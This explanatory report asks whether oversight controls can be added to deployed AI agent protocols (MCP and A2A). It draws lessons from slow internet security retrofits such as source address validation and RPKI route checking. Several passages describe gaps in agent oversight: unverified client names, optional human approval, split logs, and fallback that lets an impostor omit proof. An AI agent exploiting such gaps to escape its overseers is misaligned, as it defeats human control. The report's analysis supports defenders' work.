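# Can oversight be added to AI agent protocols after they are widely deployed?

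## What agent protocols do, and what adding oversight to them would mean

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses the steps of a task and carries them out through other software. It might search a mailbox, edit a file or pay a bill. At first, developers wrote a separate connection between each AI application and each service. An agent protocol replaces those connections with one shared set of message rules, so agents can reach tools, data and other agents made by different parties.

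Two agent protocols are in wide use. The AI company Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in November 2024 to connect AI applications to tools and data. Google released Agent2Agent (A2A) in April 2025 to let agents find one another and hand over tasks. Both projects now belong to the Agentic AI Foundation, which is part of the Linux Foundation, a host of many open-source projects. MCP moved there in December 2025 and A2A in August 2026.

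Both protocols gained users before their developers had decided how to identify an agent, limit what it may do, record what it did or stop it. Adding those controls now would be a retrofit, meaning a safeguard added to a system that many parties already use. Whether a retrofit is feasible depends largely on who would have to change their software, which is easiest to see by following a single request.

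### A booking change through MCP

Suppose a traveller asks an assistant to move a hotel booking from Friday to Saturday. In the Model Context Protocol (MCP), the assistant is the host, the application that the user sees and that runs the language model. A client inside the host connects to the hotel chain's server, which offers the tools. *Architecture* (Model Context Protocol, 2026), part of the official specification, makes the host responsible for enforcing consent and security policy. The host also keeps the full conversation and sends the server only the part it needs.

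The client first sends a message named `tools/list`. The server replies with a catalogue that lists each tool's name, a description in ordinary language and the inputs it accepts. One entry might be `change_booking`, which takes a booking number and a new date. The language model processes the catalogue and the traveller's words and selects that tool. The client then sends `tools/call` with the tool's name, the booking number and Saturday's date.

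The call includes a token, a string of characters that represents the traveller's permission. The traveller has normally granted that permission beforehand through OAuth, the web standard that allows a user to let one program act on their account with another without sharing a password. The server checks the token and the inputs, changes the booking in the hotel's system and returns a result, which the model turns into a reply to the traveller.

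Some calls need an answer from a person partway through. If Saturday costs 40 euros more, the hotel may want the traveller to agree first. *The 2026-07-28 Specification*, by two of MCP's lead maintainers (Soria Parra and Delimarsky, 2026), describes how this works in the protocol's July 2026 version. The server ends its reply with the status `input_required` and attaches the question. The client asks the user, then resends the original call with the answer.

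This exchange involves at least three parties: the developer of the assistant, the hotel chain, and the maintainers who write MCP's rules. Often there are more. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* that different organisations often build and run the client, the server and the system that issues the tokens. Of the 119 servers whose OAuth login they could test from end to end, 81 passed the user's authority on to another outside service. The hotel's server could likewise belong to a software firm that connects to the hotel's booking system. Each party can change only its own program.

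### A whole trip through A2A

Suppose the traveller wants the entire trip rearranged, including flights. The assistant could pass this job to a travel agency's AI agent. The A2A project recommends MCP for tools and A2A for agents. With MCP, the assistant selects each tool and supplies its inputs, whereas with A2A it describes the result it wants and leaves the steps to the other agent.

*A2A v1.0*, a guide for developers (Ghumare, 2026), describes the sequence. The agency publishes an agent card at a fixed address on its website. This file lists the agent's skills, its network addresses and the login it requires. The assistant fetches the card and sends a message with the request. The agency's agent normally opens a task with its own identifier, and the task passes through named states, from "submitted" and "working" to "completed", "failed", "canceled" or "rejected". The task can also pause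 in a state that shows it needs more information, a credential or a person's approval. The assistant can check on the task, follow a stream of updates, or ask to cancel it.

The assistant cannot see the work itself. A2A treats the remote agent as opaque, so that agent's tools, memory, model and plan stay hidden. If the agency's agent called the same hotel server over MCP, the assistant would see only a task in the "working" state. Anyone who wants to supervise that call has to do so at the agency or the hotel.

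### Five oversight functions

An oversight function is something that lets people control agents. Five of them matter for the booking.

The first is identity. The hotel's server uses the token to identify whose booking it is about to change. The hotel may also want to know which application or agent sent the call. An MCP request carries a client name, but in Soria Parra and Delimarsky's sample the name is plain text ("my-app") with no proof attached. The traveller also needs a way to identify the agency, since an impostor could copy its agent card and change only the address. The second part of Ghumare's *A2A v1.0* (2026) describes the remedy, which is for the agency to sign the card digitally. The signature gives no protection until the traveller's assistant verifies it. Even a valid signature shows only that the card hasn't changed since the holder of a certain key signed it, not that the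 holder deserves trust.

Permission limits, known in OAuth as scopes, govern what an agent may do once the server has let it in. The traveller's token might allow a change of date but not a cancellation or an upgrade. *Tools* (2026), another part of the Model Context Protocol specification, allows a server to leave out of its catalogue any tool that the caller's scopes do not permit, so the model would never see a cancellation tool.

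To get human approval, the assistant can show the traveller the proposed change before it sends the call, or the hotel's server can pause the call and return a question. The same part of the specification recommends, with the word "should", that a person always be able to refuse a tool call. In technical standards, "should" marks a recommendation rather than a requirement, so an assistant that moves the booking without asking still conforms to MCP.

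Records let people reconstruct what the traveller asked for, which tool the model selected, who approved the charge and what the server then did. In the booking example, different parties hold this information. The assistant's developer has the conversation, and the hotel has the record of the change to the account. If the job went through the travel agency, only the agency knows which tools its agent used. Ghumare reports that developers complain about records being split up in this way, which happens because each layer keeps its own logs.

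The last two measures are revocation and stopping. Revocation withdraws permission, so the hotel's server refuses the next call made with the traveller's token. Stopping halts work already under way, and A2A has a cancel request for this, which returns an error if the task has already ended. Neither measure gets Friday's room back once the hotel has given it to someone else.

### Where oversight can sit

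Engineers can build these functions into several places, and the places differ in how many parties have to act.

| Place | Who can change it | Whose cooperation it needs | In the booking example |
|---|---|---|---|
| The protocol's required messages | The protocol's maintainers | Developers of both clients and servers | Every call must carry proof of which application sent it |
| An optional extension | Whoever drafts the extension | Both ends, for each pair that wants it | The hotel's server gives supporting assistants a signed receipt |
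| The software libraries | The libraries' maintainers | Developers, who must install the new release | A new release rejects calls without a token unless the developer turns this off |
| The AI application | Its developer | Nobody else's | The assistant asks before any change that costs money |
| A gateway | The organisation that runs it | Nobody else's, for traffic that passes through it | An employer blocks changes above a spending limit |
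| A registry | Its operator | Applications that rely on its listings | A directory removes hotel servers that require no login |

The July 2026 version of MCP changed what messages must contain. According to Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), every request must now carry the protocol version and a statement of the features the client supports. Requests sent over the web must also show the method and the tool's name in their headers, which other equipment can read without opening the message. A gateway, a checkpoint between an organisation's agents and the services they call, can therefore block the `change_booking` tool by name. Software written for an older version doesn't send this information until somebody updates it.

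Most operators want older software to keep working. A2A handles this through fallback, which means accepting an older or unprotected connection when the other side does not support the newer one. Ghumare explains that a request with no version header counts as version 0.3, and that an agent card can list the same agent under both 0.3 and 1.0. Old clients therefore don't break, but a safeguard found only in 1.0 does not cover anyone who connects through 0.3.

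Extensions avoid the dispute over what everyone must do. In MCP, each extension has its own identifier and version number, and the client and server negotiate its use through the features they declare (Model Context Protocol Blog, 2026). The drawback is that a client without the extension keeps working as before.

Most developers use libraries of ready-made code, also known as software development kits or SDKs, instead of writing the protocol's messages themselves. A changed default in a popular library can reach many programs with little effort from their developers, but library releases can lag behind the protocol. A2A's maintainers froze version 1.0 on 12 March 2026, and Ghumare dates the general release of the matching JavaScript library to 22 July, more than four months later.

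The assistant's developer, the gateway's owner, the registry's operator and the hotel can each act without waiting for the others. The hotel, for example, can refuse any call that lacks a token. But the controls each can add cover only part of the system. Many MCP servers run on the user's own computer, as a process that the AI application starts, and Padilla (2026) notes in *Exposed by Design* that remote networks cannot reach these servers. Their messages would not pass through a gateway on the company network either. Registries are also incomplete. Padilla searched eleven sources for public MCP servers because no single one covered them adequately, and A2A has no standard registry.

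### How much is already in use

The case for acting early rests on the size of the installed base, meaning the software and services that already run on an existing version. The figure MCP's backers cite most is library downloads. *Two Years of MCP Builders* (Soria Parra and Delimarsky, 2026) reports more than 700 million in the 30 days to 23 November 2026, up from about 90 million a month a year earlier.

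Download counts are a poor guide to the number of deployments. Package registries, the public stores from which programs fetch code, count downloads, not users. Many companies' automated systems download every library again whenever they test or rebuild a program, so a team with one server may add hundreds of downloads in a month. Installing a ready-made server usually downloads the MCP library as well, and updates add more downloads. A few products also account for much of the total. AgentMarketIndex's *MCP servers ranked by measured installs*, a tracking page, listed 78,140 servers on 5 December 2026 but had install counts for only 24,806 of them. Those servers had 99 million installs over 30 days, and ten packages accounted for about 65 percent of those installs.

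Scans of the public internet produce far smaller numbers. Zhou and colleagues began with 28,715 candidate addresses and got a valid MCP reply from 7,973. Two sources cite conflicting figures for May 2026 from Censys, a company that scans the internet. Backlist's *Censys found 12,520 exposed MCP servers* (2026) gives one figure in its title, while Padilla cites more than 21,000. Counts depend on the method and the day of the scan. Of 464 servers that Padilla confirmed in one scan in July 2026, 41.6 percent had disappeared three days later.

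Scans, unlike downloads, undercount deployments, because they miss servers on laptops and inside company networks. MCP servers are generally meant to run in those places, according to Censys' *MCP Servers on the Internet*. The true number must be higher than what scans find and well below the download total.

Counts of actual calls come closer to measuring use. Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP Usage Surged as the Protocol Went Stateless* (2026) reports that by August 2026, MCP tool calls from ChatGPT users had reached 98 times their January level. The article gives no starting number, and it notes that one user request often produces several calls, so the number of people involved has probably grown more slowly. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) counted over 950 servers in the directory of its Claude assistant in July, with millions of people using them daily. For A2A, Ghumare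 cites support from more than 150 organisations, but that figure doesn't measure how many agents exchange tasks.

### What "added later" can mean

Adding oversight to a widely deployed protocol can mean four things. A safeguard can be *written* into the standard, *supported* by the libraries and applications people use, *switched on* by those who run the software, or *enforced*, so that any party without it is refused.

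The mid-call question to the traveller illustrates the distance between them. MCP's maintainers wrote the feature, called elicitation, into the June 2025 version. Anthropic's *MCP servers can now ship skills, run tasks, and more with Claude* (2026) announced its general availability in Claude on 24 November 2026, some 17 months later. Even with that support, users see a question only if the server's operator has decided that an action calls for one. *Claude的MCP迎来升级* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, gives two examples: GitHub, which stores software code, can make the user type a repository's name before an agent deletes it, and the database service Supabase can ask for confirmation before a destructive command. Enforcement would go further, with the hotel's server turning away any assistant that did not declare that it can put questions to its user.

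A safeguard can stall at any of these points. MCP has had rules for OAuth since March 2025, yet 40.55 percent of the live servers that Zhou and colleagues found exposed their tools without authentication. Most of those they sampled, however, looked like tests or demonstrations. The stages can also happen out of order. An employer can enforce a spending limit at its gateway even if no standard includes one, but the limit would cover only its own staff. The hotel could impose an equally strict requirement on the public, but it would lose the bookings of every traveller whose assistant did not yet meet it.

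## Why safeguards added late tend to spread slowly

A hotel that requires a new safeguard loses bookings immediately, but it can wait without losing anything until something goes wrong. Every party on a shared network faces a similar choice, and the best option depends on how many others have already adopted the safeguard. Economists call this a network effect. *Bootstrapping the Adoption of Internet Security Protocols* (Ozment and Schechter, 2006) used network effects to explain why security improvements to the internet had been so hard to spread.

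### The adoption threshold

In their model, each party compares the benefit of a safeguard with its cost and can wait until the benefit is larger. In its simplest form, a party adopts if

s + v·x > c

Here s is the benefit the party gets even if nobody else has the safeguard, and c is the cost. The share of parties that have already adopted is x, and v is the extra benefit a party would get if everyone had adopted. Setting the two sides equal gives the adoption threshold, the share that must have adopted before adopting pays for the next party:

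x* = (c − s)/v

Suppose that adopting a safeguard has a cost of c = 10. It brings a benefit of s = 2 even if nobody else adopts it, plus a further benefit that rises with the share of parties that have adopted it, up to v = 16. The values of s, v and c in this section are illustrations, not measurements. With these values, adopting is worthwhile only once more than (10 − 2)/16, or 50%, of parties have adopted. At 40% adoption, a newcomer's benefit would be 8.4, which is less than the cost, so it stays out. At 60%, the benefit would be 11.6, so it joins. If everyone adopted, each party would get a benefit of 18, but the first to adopt would get only 2, so nobody starts. Ozment and Schechter call this the bootstrapping problem and list six ways around it.

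| Remedy | How it works in the model | With the illustrative numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Mandate for everyone | Staying out now carries a penalty, which adopters avoid | A penalty of 4 lowers the threshold to 25% |
| Mandate for some | A rule compels enough parties to pass the threshold | If the rule binds just over 50%, the rest gain by following |
| Subsidy | The cost c falls | A subsidy of 4 also lowers the threshold to 25% |
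| Bundling | The safeguard comes with something useful, which raises s | A standalone benefit of 10 removes the threshold |
| Adoption inside one organisation | Members deal mostly with each other | For them x is near 100% from the start |
| Coordination | A group agrees to move together | A group of just over 50% gains at once |

The formula simplifies by assuming that the shared benefit grows in a straight line. Ozment and Schechter draw a curve that rises quickly and then flattens, because the first few partners add more value than later ones. If the shared benefit grew with the square root of x, the threshold in the example would be 25% instead of 50%. The exact percentage therefore matters less than whether the earliest adopters gain anything.

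Rosasco and Larochelle, in *Lessons from the Success of SSH*, describe Secure Shell (SSH), a program for controlling a distant computer over an encrypted connection, as one of the rare cases in which a safer tool largely replaced an entrenched one, telnet. SSH did the same job and was easier to use, and network effects did little to hold it back. Ozment and Schechter add that organisations used it mostly to reach their own servers, so each one got nearly the full benefit without waiting for others to adopt it.

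But safeguards that succeed inside organisations don't always spread beyond them. IPsec, a standard for encrypting and authenticating any internet traffic, was used mainly for private connections between companies and their own staff. According to Ozment and Schechter, that use did nothing to spur adoption elsewhere. Similarly, a company that puts a gateway in front of its AI agents can benefit immediately, but the gateway gives outside services little reason to change.

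### When the benefit goes to others

Some safeguards mostly benefit third parties and give the adopter almost nothing. Economists call this kind of unpriced benefit to others an externality. In a well-studied example from the internet, the sender of a data packet can forge its source address. An attacker can put a victim's address on requests to thousands of servers, which then flood the victim with replies. The operator of the attacker's network could stop this by checking the source addresses on outgoing packets, but that check protects other people's networks and doesn't stop forged packets from reaching the operator's own.

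In the model, neither s nor v affects the operator's decision, because other networks' filtering protects it whether or not it filters. Filtering therefore brings the operator a benefit of 0 at a cost of 10, which isn't worthwhile at any level of adoption. Only a penalty or subsidy larger than 10 would change that.

*SAVing the Internet* (Lone, Korczyński and colleagues, 2020) identifies two further problems. Customers and other networks usually can't see whether an operator filters, so filtering doesn't improve its reputation. A handful of networks that allow forged addresses is also enough to keep the attack possible, even if the others filter.

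Many networks filter, contrary to the prediction that none would. Luckie, Beverly and colleagues, in *Network Hygiene, Incentives, and Regulation*, found that at least a quarter of the networks tested in the year to August 2019 did not filter, which leaves up to three quarters that did. Lone and colleagues call this level of compliance remarkable given the incentives. Among the internet providers they studied, those that made certain other security efforts also filtered more, so some operators probably see filtering as part of running a network properly. But such goodwill no longer seems to bring in new adopters, since Luckie and colleagues found no measurable increase in filtering over the preceding decade.

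Appeals to the remaining operators did not help much. Many networks had joined an industry scheme that publicly committed them to filtering. In tests that probably came from visitors to those networks, 25% allowed forged addresses, about the same as the 22% among networks in general. *Deployment of Source Address Validation by Network Operators* (Lone, Frik and colleagues, 2022) reports a randomised trial with 2,320 operators whose networks lacked the check. Operators received notices by private email, through national security teams or on public mailing lists, and some messages appealed to social norms or reciprocity. None of these approaches significantly raised adoption above that of a control group that received nothing. Operators said they didn't filter because they lacked time and expertise.

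This fits the model, since a notice changes neither the benefit nor the cost of filtering. Luckie and colleagues argue that the only likely way to reach the remaining networks is for equipment makers to switch filtering on by default. Operators would then have the safeguard without doing anything, and only those who wanted to remove it would have to act.

### Signing and checking

Many safeguards require one party to attach proof to a message or record, and the other to verify that proof and act on the result. Suppose 60% of parties sign, 30% check, and the two choices are independent. Only 18% of exchanges (0.6 × 0.3) are then protected, and raising the signing share to 90% brings that figure only to 27%. Each side also has a reason to wait for the other, because neither signing nor checking is much use alone.

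The 18% estimate assumes that every party handles the same amount of traffic and is equally likely to deal with any other. If the few parties that check receive most of the traffic, the protected share could be much higher.

Safeguards that prove who sent a message are also hard to introduce gradually. Suppose some assistants begin to attach proof of identity to their calls, and the hotel receives a call without any. The sender may be an impostor, or an honest assistant that nobody has updated. If the hotel accepts such calls, impostors can leave out the proof, but if it refuses them, it loses real customers. *Network protocols and their use* (2019), from APNIC, the internet address registry for the Asia-Pacific region, makes the same point about internet routing, that a credential can mark good information, but its absence can't mark bad information until everyone uses credentials.

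Ozment and Schechter treat the lost contact as an extra cost, which is highest when few others have adopted. If refusing everyone without proof would cost 8 at the start and fall to zero at full adoption, a party adopts when

s + v·x > c + 8(1 − x)

With the earlier numbers, the threshold rises from 50% to about 67%.

Much of this problem goes away if services can find out who has adopted the safeguard. If an assistant's developer publishes a trustworthy statement that its calls are always signed, the hotel can refuse unsigned calls in that assistant's name and still accept older assistants. SSH uses a simpler method. It keeps a record of servers that have identified themselves and checks that they do so again. This works because people usually return to the same servers, although it leaves the first connection open to attack. An agent that often contacts services for the first time would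 get less protection.

### The installed base

Even when a safeguard is worth adopting, old software remains in use for a long time. Suppose that 5% of the remaining old installations are upgraded each month. After a year, 54% (0.95¹²) are still running the old software. After two years 29% are, and the share takes almost four years to drop below 10%. These numbers are also illustrations, and a constant rate is probably optimistic, since well-maintained installations tend to be upgraded early and abandoned ones may never be.

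People can also keep installing the old version of a popular protocol. If they add 2% to the remaining old installations each month, the total after a year is 69% of the original number instead of 54%.

*Installed Base and Compatibility* (Farrell and Saloner, 1986) examines what happens when users move to a new standard gradually. The first to move are temporarily incompatible with most other users, so they bear a disproportionate share of the burden of the change. The result can be "excess inertia", in which users stay with an old standard even though they would be better off if all of them switched. A change can also go through too easily, which Farrell and Saloner call "excess momentum", because those who switch may ignore the harm to people left on the old standard.

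Lock-in occurs when users find it harder to leave a system than to stay, even if something better exists. Farrell and Klemperer, in *Coordination and Lock-In*, attribute it to switching costs and network effects. They write that competition between incompatible networks is unstable at first but later tips towards one winner, after which newcomers find it hard to enter. This is a reason to add a safeguard to the dominant protocol rather than build a safer rival, which would have to persuade users to give up their existing connections as well as pay for the safeguard.

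Not all economists accept that network effects cause markets to fail. Ozment and Schechter cite Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis, who found little evidence of such failures and argued that private deals or government action usually correct them. They also cite earlier work by Farrell and Saloner, in which identical firms that know each other's interests always move to the better standard, and inertia comes from uncertainty about what others will do. If that is right, a credible public commitment by a few large firms could achieve a lot without any penalty. It would not help where only others benefit, because the firms would not gain from coordinating.

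### Practical lessons from earlier protocols

Internet engineers reached similar conclusions from experience. *What Makes for a Successful Protocol?* (Thaler and Aboba, 2008; RFC 5218) compared successful and unsuccessful protocols and found that the most important factors in early success were meeting a real need and allowing gradual adoption, with some benefit from the start. Ideally, every organisation that had to make a change would gain from it. Protocols that helped when only one end changed did better than those that required both to change.

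Good security was not among the factors that mattered early. Attackers often ignore a protocol until it is popular enough to be a useful target, and by then many systems already use it. Thaler and Aboba do not treat weak initial security as necessarily fatal. WEP, the original encryption for Wi-Fi, was badly designed but spread because each wireless network could switch it on independently. Engineers could later develop replacements because the wider Wi-Fi standard allowed extensions. Flaws were far more dangerous in designs that nobody could extend. Some early online games, for example, failed because their makers could not protect them sufficiently against cheating.

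*Planning for Protocol Adoption and Subsequent Transitions* (RFC 8170; Thaler, 2017) discusses how to move from an old mechanism to a new one. Everyone can switch at once on a "flag day", but this becomes impractical with large numbers of parties. The alternative is to run both mechanisms side by side for a time. Operators then have to maintain two systems, and the longer the overlap lasts, the more new installations the old one may gain.

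Thaler recommends that planners find out what is already in use, explain what each party stands to gain, and state what must happen before the next phase begins. The old mechanism might end on a fixed date, as analogue television broadcasts did in the United States in June 2009, or once its use falls below a certain level. Planners also need a way to measure progress, a fallback plan and a way to reach people who don't follow standards work.

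Competing companies are especially reluctant to make changes because each fears losing customers if its change breaks something. Thaler credits the Internet Society, a non-profit, with solving this problem for World IPv6 Launch, an event to promote the newer system of internet addresses. The society persuaded competitors to switch within the same period. If hotel chains made a similar agreement, the first to refuse outdated assistants would face much less risk.

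### Power, law and attackers

The simple model counts every party equally, but real networks have gatekeepers that handle so much traffic that others must meet their conditions. Ozment and Schechter give the example of Visa and Mastercard, which required online merchants to encrypt their web connections. For a merchant, losing card payments would have been far more expensive than complying. One such requirement can lead thousands of parties to adopt a safeguard, regardless of how many had adopted it before. The model also doesn't cover why a gatekeeper would set such conditions, or whether they would benefit anyone else.

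Law enters the formula only as a penalty, and the penalty has less effect when violations go undetected. If authorities detect one violation in four, a penalty of 4 has an expected value of 1, and the threshold in the first example falls to 44% instead of 25%. Detection can be hard, as it is with forged source addresses. Luckie and colleagues note that victims can rarely trace an attack to the network that let it out, and that US law generally does not hold networks responsible for traffic that merely passes through them. Also, no government can impose a rule on the whole internet.

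Attackers may leave a weakness alone while easier targets exist, so the benefit of fixing it looks small until the attacks begin. They can also exploit fallback to older or unprotected connections. Thaler warns that an attacker can claim not to understand the stronger of two protocols to force the use of the weaker one. Even at 90% adoption, an impostor could send the hotel a call with no proof of identity, just as an old assistant would, and the hotel would still change the booking.

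## Internet routing: checking who may announce an address (RPKI)

In internet routing, the holder of an address can publish proof of who may announce it, where anyone can look it up. An impostor therefore gains nothing by leaving out the proof, at least for one kind of attack. Engineers published the main standards in 2012 and 2013, but most routes had no such proof until 2024, and most networks still don't check it themselves.

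### How one network can take another's traffic

The internet consists of tens of thousands of independently run networks, each with its own number. They use the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP) to tell one another which addresses they can reach. Three engineers sketched the protocol on two napkins in 1989, according to Cloudflare's *Making progress on routing security* (2024).

A network announces a block of addresses to its neighbours. Each neighbour that accepts the announcement adds its own number to the path and passes it on. A distant network may receive several paths to the same block, and it typically prefers one from a customer, or the shortest. If an address falls in two announced blocks, routers follow the smaller, more specific one. The White House Office of the National Cyber Director's *Roadmap to Enhancing Internet Routing Security* (2024) explains that BGP, the protocol networks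 use to make these announcements, has no built-in way to check that the first network on a path has any right to the addresses.

On 24 February 2008 this took YouTube offline in much of the world. *YouTube Hijacking*, by RIPE NCC, the internet address registry for Europe and the Middle East, gives the timeline. YouTube was announcing a block of 1,024 addresses. At 18:47 UTC Pakistan Telecom, trying to block the site, announced 256 of them, including all three the website used. PCCW Global, which connected Pakistan Telecom to other networks, passed the announcement on. Within two minutes it had spread as far as it would among the networks RIPE NCC monitors, and YouTube's traffic went to Pakistan.

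YouTube took 80 minutes to respond. It first announced the same 256 addresses, which won back only part of the traffic, and then announced two blocks of 128. These smaller blocks were more specific, but they reached only 21 of RIPE NCC's monitoring points, compared with 105 for the block of 256. The hijack ended at 21:01, when PCCW withdrew Pakistan Telecom's routes.

PCCW could have prevented this by accepting only announcements for addresses its customer was entitled to use. CircleID's *Pakistan Hijacks YouTube* describes the underlying problem as "transitive trust". Every other network relied on PCCW to check the announcements and had no good way to check them itself.

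### From certificate to rejected route

The Resource Public Key Infrastructure (RPKI) lets networks check who may announce an address block. The five regional registries that allocate internet addresses issue each address holder a digital certificate listing its address blocks and network numbers. The holder then signs a Route Origin Authorization, or origin record, which states what network may originate a block and how small a piece of it that network may announce. The record goes into a public repository.

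A network that receives announcements runs software that downloads the records from all the repositories and verifies their signatures. The software sends the network's routers a list of address blocks, network numbers and size limits, and the routers compare each incoming announcement with the list. The routers do no cryptography. This matters because, according to CircleID, earlier proposals for securing BGP risked overloading routers' processors.

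The comparison, called route origin validation, has three possible results. Suppose YouTube had signed a record in 2008 that allowed its network to announce the block of 1,024 addresses and nothing smaller.

| Announcement | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| YouTube announces all 1,024 addresses | Valid | The network and the size match the record |
| Pakistan Telecom announces 256 of them | Invalid | Wrong network, and the block is too small |
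| YouTube announces 256 of them to win traffic back | Invalid | Right network, but the block is too small |
| A university that has signed nothing announces its own block | Not found | No record covers the block |

The recommended policy is never to use an invalid route, so YouTube's own emergency announcement would also have failed unless a record already allowed smaller blocks of addresses. A newly signed record takes time to have any effect. *RoVista+* (Chung, 2026) measured a delay of 60 to 120 minutes between a change to a record and its enforcement by routers.

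Networks still accept "not found" routes because refusing them would cut off everyone who has not signed. When the standards were new, that would have cut off nearly the whole internet. In July 2026 it would still have cut off about a third of all routes, based on figures in Ipregistry's *RPKI Covers 67% of Routes* (2026). Unsigned blocks therefore remain as exposed as YouTube's was in 2008.

For blocks with a record, however, checking works before everyone has adopted it. A router can accept announcements for blocks with no signed record and refuse only those that contradict one. This avoids most of the lost contact that makes early checking so disruptive with other safeguards.

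Dropping invalid routes can still cut off honest networks, because records can be wrong. APNIC's *Routing security in APAC* (2026) reports that 2.0% of IPv4 routes were invalid in February 2026. (IPv4 is the older system of internet addresses, still more widely used than IPv6.) The most common cause was a mismatch between the network numbers in the record and the announcement, which APNIC treats mainly as a record-keeping problem. *China Rolls out the ROAs*, from the internet traffic monitoring company Kentik, reports that North Korea lost its entire connection because of a mistake in the record for its four address blocks.

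### How far signing and checking have come

According to NANOG's *RPKI ROV Deployment Reaches Major Milestone* (2024), a majority of IPv4 routes first had valid records on 1 May 2024. That was more than eleven years after the rules for origin validation appeared. Growth has been faster since then.

| Date | Development | Source |
|---|---|---|
| February 2012 | Engineers publish the design of RPKI | White House Office of the National Cyber Director |
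| January 2013 | The rules for route origin validation follow | White House Office of the National Cyber Director |
| Late 2023 | Records cover a majority of IPv6 routes | NANOG |
| May 2024 | Records cover a majority of IPv4 routes | NANOG |
| February 2026 | 60.3% of IPv4 routes are valid | APNIC |
| April to July 2026 | China's coverage rises from 4% to 81% | Kentik |
| 26 July 2026 | Records cover 67.2% of all announced blocks | Ipregistry |

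The July figure breaks down into 65.6% of IPv4 blocks and 73.5% of IPv6 blocks. Blocks vary enormously in size, so the share of addresses can differ a lot from the share of routes. APNIC's *RPKI's 2025 year in review* (2026) counted 1.82 billion IPv4 addresses with origin records at the end of 2025, 10% more than a year before. That is about 42% of all possible IPv4 addresses, many of which are not in use on the public internet.

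Signing is easy to measure because the records and the announcements are both public, so anyone can compare them. Checking is harder to measure because it happens inside a network's own routers, under rules outsiders can't see. Researchers have to infer it by finding or creating an invalid route and testing which networks can still reach the addresses behind it.

The results are hard to interpret because a network that cannot reach the test address may itself be rejecting the route, or may buy its connection from a provider that does. Chung's earlier method, which relied on invalid routes that already existed, also has fewer to test with. The number of usable routes fell from 40 or 50 to about five as more networks filtered them out.

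His newer method creates its own invalid route. The team controls a block of addresses, the records for that block, and the server from which other networks must download those records. It can send a false record to one validator (the software that verifies signatures) at a time, so that only networks using that validator see the team's route as invalid. It then observes which networks lose contact. Networks that always lose contact at the same moment as their provider are probably relying on the provider's filter, while those that check for themselves lose contact at different times. When Comcast's validator received the false record, 94 networks lost contact at once.

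Of the 21,827 networks that Chung's team measured, 2,942 (13%) were protected and only 1,127 (5%) did the checking themselves. APNIC's report on its region found that 26.6% of measurement points were behind a network that rejects invalid routes in February 2026. The two methods count different things, so the higher figure is not evidence of a trend. The rate also differed widely between regions, at 61.3% in the North American registry's area and 13.2% in the Asia-Pacific.

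The 5% of networks that check routes include many of the largest. When a large carrier rejects an invalid route, it also keeps that route from the smaller networks behind it, most of which don't check routes themselves. Kentik found that invalid routes rarely reach more than a third of the internet. This is much more protection than if every network had to protect itself, in which case a 67% signing rate and a 5% checking rate would cover about 3% of cases.

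According to APNIC, checking lags behind signing because signing carries little risk, has a clear benefit and comes with good tools, while operators fear that checking will drop traffic or block legitimate customers. The White House office adds that some operators would have to replace routers that can't check routes, and that the harm from bad routing often falls on others.

### What sped adoption up

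All five regional registries have made signing easier by offering a hosted service. The registry manages the certificates, keys and publication, and the address holder fills in a web form or uses an automated interface.

National registries and large carriers can go further and sign in bulk. China's national registry, CNNIC, was responsible for most of the jump in 2026. Between 1 April and 20 July, its published authorisations (each a combination of a block, a network and a size limit) rose from 2,336 to 95,535, with a single signed record accounting for nearly 20,000 of them. This raised coverage across the Asia-Pacific region from 55% to 77%. The year before, coverage in Indonesia had risen from 66% to 91% in three months, according to APNIC's *Securing Indonesia's Internet* (2025). Although the global average has risen slowly, coverage rose very quickly in these cases, where one body could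 act for many networks.

Signing also became more useful as large networks began to filter. The White House office reported in 2024 that most "Tier 1" providers, which reach the whole internet without paying another network to carry their traffic, were rejecting invalid routes from at least some neighbours. It called this an inflection point, after which anyone who signed would benefit. For the adoption threshold, which networks check matters more than how many do. IPinfo's *RPKI Adoption Is Accelerating* reports that Sparkle, another global carrier, began rejecting invalid routes in February 2026. Cloudflare, which delivers content for many websites, runs a public validator, and Chung found networks that used it to do their own filtering.

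Cloudflare also gave customers a way to check whether their provider filters invalid routes. Its site Is BGP Safe Yet? tracks which networks reject them and hosts two test addresses, one with a valid route and one with an invalid route. If someone can reach the address with the invalid route, their provider is not filtering. This public test gave providers a reputational reason to act, whereas operators get no similar public credit for blocking forged source addresses. No study in this report separates the test's effect from that of other changes in the same years.

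The evidence for industry pledges is weaker. *US Government Networks Get a Security Boost* (Polk, 2024) describes Mutually Agreed Norms for Routing Security (MANRS), a voluntary programme that the Internet Society has supported for years. The White House office credits its outreach with part of the growth in RPKI. Kentik notes that China Telecom joined in late 2020 after a decade of involvement in major routing errors, and that no major leak involving a Chinese carrier has occurred since. But membership did not lead quickly to signing. In April 2026, more than five years after the company joined, its main network had four published authorisations. By July, once CNNIC had acted, it had 2,768. MANRS members also did no better than other networks at blocking forged source addresses.

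### US government pressure

In 2024, the United States had valid records for 39% of its routes, compared with about 70% in Europe. The federal government contributed to this gap because it held roughly 21% of the IPv4 addresses in the North American registry's region and had signed few of them. One obstacle was that agencies needed an agreement with the registry to use its RPKI service but could not accept its standard terms on indemnity, bankruptcy and governing law. The White House office and the registry negotiated separate terms. The White House then expected agreements to cover more than 60% of the address space that the government announces, according to Communications Daily's *White House Releases 'Roadmap' of Border Gateway Security Best Practices* (2024).

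The main proposal for private networks came from the telecoms regulator, the Federal Communications Commission. In June, the FCC (2024) proposed requiring every broadband provider to write a plan for introducing RPKI, and nine of the largest to report data each quarter. Smaller providers would show their plans only on request. The proposal did not directly order anyone to filter.

The proposal has not advanced since. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *FCC Proposes Secure Routing Plans for Providers* (2024), the FCC based its authority mainly on its then-recent decision to classify home broadband as a telecommunications service. A federal appeals court overturned that decision in January 2025. The FCC's *Unified Agenda of Federal Regulatory and Deregulatory Actions* (2026), from August, still lists the proposal, but as a long-term action whose next step is "undetermined", and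 it records no step after September 2024.

Measures for the government's own networks fared better. In January 2025, President Biden signed an executive order that gave civilian agencies 120 days to create origin records for their addresses (Federal Register, 2025). It also began a process to require internet providers with federal contracts to sign their routes and reject invalid ones. President Trump's June 2025 amendment, *Sustaining Select Efforts To Strengthen the Nation's Cybersecurity* (Federal Register, 2025), deleted a sentence that described BGP as vulnerable and an instruction to publish new technical guidance, but it kept the agencies' duty to create origin records and the contracting process.

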